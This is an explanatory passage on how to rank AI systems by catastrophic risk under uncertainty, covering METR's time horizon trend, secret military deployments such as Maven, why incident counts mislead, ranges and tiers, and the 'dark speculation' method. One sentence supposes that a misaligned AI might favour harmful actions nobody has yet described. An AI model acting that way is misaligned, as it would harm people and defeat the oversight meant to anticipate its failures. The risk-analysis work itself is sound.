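METR's time horizon trend looks more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. In its January note, METR said it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

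Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

For a ranking, the trend in horizons mainly helps in judging how soon to recheck an entry for a general-purpose model. An entry for a pump controller with fixed software can stay valid for much longer, unless many more plants install the controller. The trend does not show that a model with ten times the horizon is ten times as dangerous.

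### Hidden deployments

Military secrecy hides some systems altogether. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says that even basic information about which types of AI the Pentagon is adopting is often hidden from Congress and the public. Just Security, a website on national security law, calls AI a "double black box" when its workings are hard to explain and its use is classified. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, says these systems are likely to remain highly classified and to be tested to different standards in different countries. A public ranking may therefore cover the more open armies best, but better coverage is not evidence that their systems are the most dangerous.

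Some of the missing information may never have been collected. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of the platform's identifications in Iran were correct. If nobody measured the error rate, declassifying Maven's records would not reveal it. The Pentagon has told its staff to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, but in 2025 it cut its main operational testing office roughly in half. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but neither existed by August 2026.

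Private companies also hide uses of AI, and surveys can miss these uses. A trading firm does not want to describe a profitable model to its rivals, and employees may paste confidential files into a chatbot without telling anyone.

Indirect evidence can sometimes narrow the range. According to Pentagon data cited by Kane and Chaudhry, American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If an analyst assumes that Maven contributed to at least a tenth of them, its exposure was between 1,300 and 13,000 strikes, which is a wide range but a usable one.

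### Why incident counts can't rank system types

It is tempting to rank system types by their number of entries in a public catalogue such as the AI Incident Database. The trouble is that

reported incidents = number of uses × chance of an incident per use × share of incidents reported.

Suppose a catalogue lists 300 incidents involving chat assistants and 3 involving a secret image-recognition program. If people had 3 billion conversations with the assistants, there was one reported incident per 10 million conversations. The catalogue would list the same 3 incidents for the secret program whether it had processed 30,000 images or 300 million. With 30,000 images, its rate would be one per 10,000, 1,000 times the assistants' rate. With 300 million, it would be one per 100 million, a tenth of the assistants' rate.

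Under-reporting distorts the comparison further. If only one in a hundred of the secret program's incidents became public, compared with one in ten for the assistants, its relative rate would be another ten times higher. Conversations and images are also not really comparable units. The driverless-car figures avoid this problem because they compare the cars with human drivers in the same unit.

No incident catalogue is complete. An entry is useful evidence that a type of harm can happen, but the number of entries is a bad measure of how often it does. A complete catalogue that recorded how serious each incident was would be enough to compare the harm that whole classes of system had already done. Comparing individual systems, or predicting what will happen as use grows, would also require the number of uses.

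### Ranges, scenarios and provisional tiers

The simplest way to report ignorance is to give a range instead of a single figure. Suppose an analyst knows a system's failure rate and its number of uses only to within a factor of ten either way. If both are at the top or both at the bottom of their ranges, the number of failures could be a hundred times higher or lower than the central estimate. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a range with the same level of confidence as the original two extends a factor of about 26 either way, which is still too wide to separate most pairs of systems.

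Where records are missing, experts have to supply the ranges. An organiser can ask each expert for a low, central and high estimate, and test their judgement on questions with known answers. People are often overconfident, and an expert whose 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time should give wider ones.

Scenarios are useful when the ranking depends on one unknown, such as whether the strongest models stay on their developers' servers. A general-purpose model might rank below a common trading algorithm if it stays there, but above it if somebody steals the model and publishes it. An average of the two cases would describe neither, so it is more useful to publish both rankings, much as the 2025 Delphi study gave separate results with and without extra mitigation. Readers will still want to know how likely each scenario is, and will have to guess if the analyst doesn't give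 an estimate.

Another method is to put a system in a higher tier until evidence justifies a lower one. Toh and Jain's access tiers allow this, and Blanchard and colleagues treat poorly understood weapons similarly. This method gives developers a reason to produce evidence, but a regulator can't apply it to a system that nobody has disclosed. And if most new systems start in the top tier, that tier no longer distinguishes between them.

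Companies can apply a similar idea to their own models by leaving a safety margin, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. If a company tests every six months and the relevant ability grows as fast as METR's time horizons, that ability could triple between tests, so the company would have to act when a model reached about a third of the level it considered dangerous.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse. But without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a safety margin is large enough.

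### How "dark speculation" works

All these methods require somebody to have thought of the harm. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a method, which they call "dark speculation", for imagining catastrophes in the third group before they happen.

Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. In one year's version, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the amount of explosive, the time of day and the direction of the wind. No such attack has ever happened, but with that much detail an insurer can work out which of its customers would claim. Carpenter and colleagues would add an estimate of probability and repeat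 the exercise regularly for AI:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. It sets out who acts, what they do and in what order. Ideally it also includes a point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster.
2. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
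3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and revise their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimate.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

In simplified form, the combined estimate is

expected yearly loss = (λ_O × ξ_O) + (λ_I × ξ_I),

where λ is how often events happen, ξ is the average loss from each, and O and I stand for observed and imagined events. An analyst who doesn't speculate still notices some share π of the imagined risk, and underestimates the total by (1 − π) × λ_I × ξ_I. If the imagined events would happen once a century and cost $50 billion each, they add $500 million a year. An analyst who notices a fifth of that risk misses $400 million.

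This result follows largely from the assumptions, so it is less impressive than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, and that an analyst who doesn't speculate can't produce a better estimate. If underwriters consistently exaggerate, more stories will make the total less accurate. The events must also be distinct, because ten stories about slightly different attacks on the same power grid could count one danger ten times.

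Carpenter and colleagues guard against exaggeration mainly by keeping the writers separate from the underwriters, so that a frightening story can still get a very low probability. They admit that this fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, in which case somebody who ignored the exercise might have a more accurate view. They also warn that people tend to imagine events like those they already know, and that terrorists could learn from published stories. A misaligned AI might favour harmful actions that nobody had yet described, so some stories may have to stay secret.

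Carpenter and colleagues propose the method and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. To rank system types with it, an agency would need to put similar effort into each type. If it commissioned 50 stories about general-purpose models and two about grid controllers, the models might rank first mainly because more people had written about them.

### Two systems with overlapping ranges

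Suppose two AI systems could cause equally bad catastrophes, and experts can give only a range for the yearly probability that each system does so. The range is 0.1% to 1% for system A, which might be a specialised system with a long record, and 0.001% to 10% for system B, which might be a new general-purpose model. The experts spread their belief evenly across each range on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold step within a range is equally likely, and they treat the two uncertainties as independent.

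B's range contains four tenfold steps, each with a 25% chance of holding the true figure. If the figure is between 1% and 10%, B is certainly riskier than A. If it is between 0.1% and 1%, the two are equally likely to be riskier. In the two lower steps, A is always riskier. The chance that B is riskier is therefore

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, or 37.5%.

The mean of a range from a to b, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, is

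(b − a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a).

For A that is (1 − 0.1) ÷ ln(10) ≈ 0.39%, and for B it is (10 − 0.001) ÷ ln(10,000) ≈ 1.09%.

| Way of ranking | A | B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.39% | 1.09% | B |
| Chance of being the riskier system | 62.5% | 37.5% | A |
| Worst case in the range | 1% | 10% | B |

Someone who wants to prevent as many catastrophes as possible should normally use the mean, because it is the overall chance of a catastrophe next year, given what the experts know. Ranking by the most probable order is more likely to identify the riskier system correctly, but it ignores how much riskier that system is. It can also produce a cycle. Suppose three more systems each have three equally likely probabilities: 2, 4 or 9% for D, 1, 6 or 8% for E, and 3, 5 or 7% for F. D is riskier than E, E is riskier than F, and F is riskier than D, each in five of the nine possible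 combinations.

Ranking by worst case puts B first by a factor of ten. This could suit a government that puts avoiding a ruinous outcome above almost everything else, but the ranking depends entirely on the top of the range, usually the figure with the least evidence behind it.

About 90% of B's mean also comes from the top step. If a good test showed that B's probability was no higher than 1%, its mean would fall to about 0.14%, and A would rank first by the mean as well. B is therefore worth studying first, even for someone who thinks A is probably more dangerous.

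### Does precaution reward speculation?

Critics can object that such methods let people raise a system's rank just by imagining worse outcomes. Raising the top of B's range from 10% to 50% would increase its mean to about 4.6%, more than four times its previous value, without any new evidence. A campaigner could push any new technology to the top of a ranking this way, and money might go to an imaginary danger instead of a machine that injures people every month.

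However, ranking only well-documented risks, and so leaving B out, treats B as less dangerous than A despite a 37.5% chance that it is more dangerous. It also gives developers a reason not to test their systems and armies a reason to classify their records, since either could keep a system low in the ranking.

The reply is a good reason to include poorly understood risks, but it doesn't justify any particular upper limit. Analysts can make the limit harder to abuse by explaining how a probability that high could arise, saying what evidence would lower it, and also publishing the result for a smaller upper limit. In this example, B has the higher mean only if the top of its range is above about 3.2%. Readers who find 10% absurd but 5% plausible would then know that the ranking stays the same.

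### When to leave a pair unranked

A partial order ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. Under one strict rule, a system ranks above another only if its whole range is higher. Suppose system C, which schedules maintenance, has a yearly probability of catastrophe between 0.0001% and 0.0005%. A and B both rank above C, because even B's lowest figure is twice C's highest. The ranges for A and B overlap, so those two systems remain unranked relative to each other.

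A ranking that leaves some pairs open is better than a full list when reasonable ways of ranking give different answers, as they do for A and B, and when readers will use the ranking for different purposes. An insurer and a defence ministry may want different measures, and a single list would hide that choice from both. Open pairs also show where more evidence would help most.

The strict rule can be too cautious. If A's range slightly overlapped C's, the rule would leave them unranked even though A was almost certainly riskier. Analysts can relax the rule by ranking any pair whose order they consider at least 90% likely. A and B would still be unranked, because their order is only 62.5% likely. If the ranges are very wide, even the relaxed rule may leave nearly every pair unranked, which would make the report of little use.

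A full order is sometimes unavoidable. An agency that can investigate only one system this year has to choose between A and B even though their ranges overlap. It can use the mean for that decision, publish the partial order alongside it, and give a date for reviewing both.
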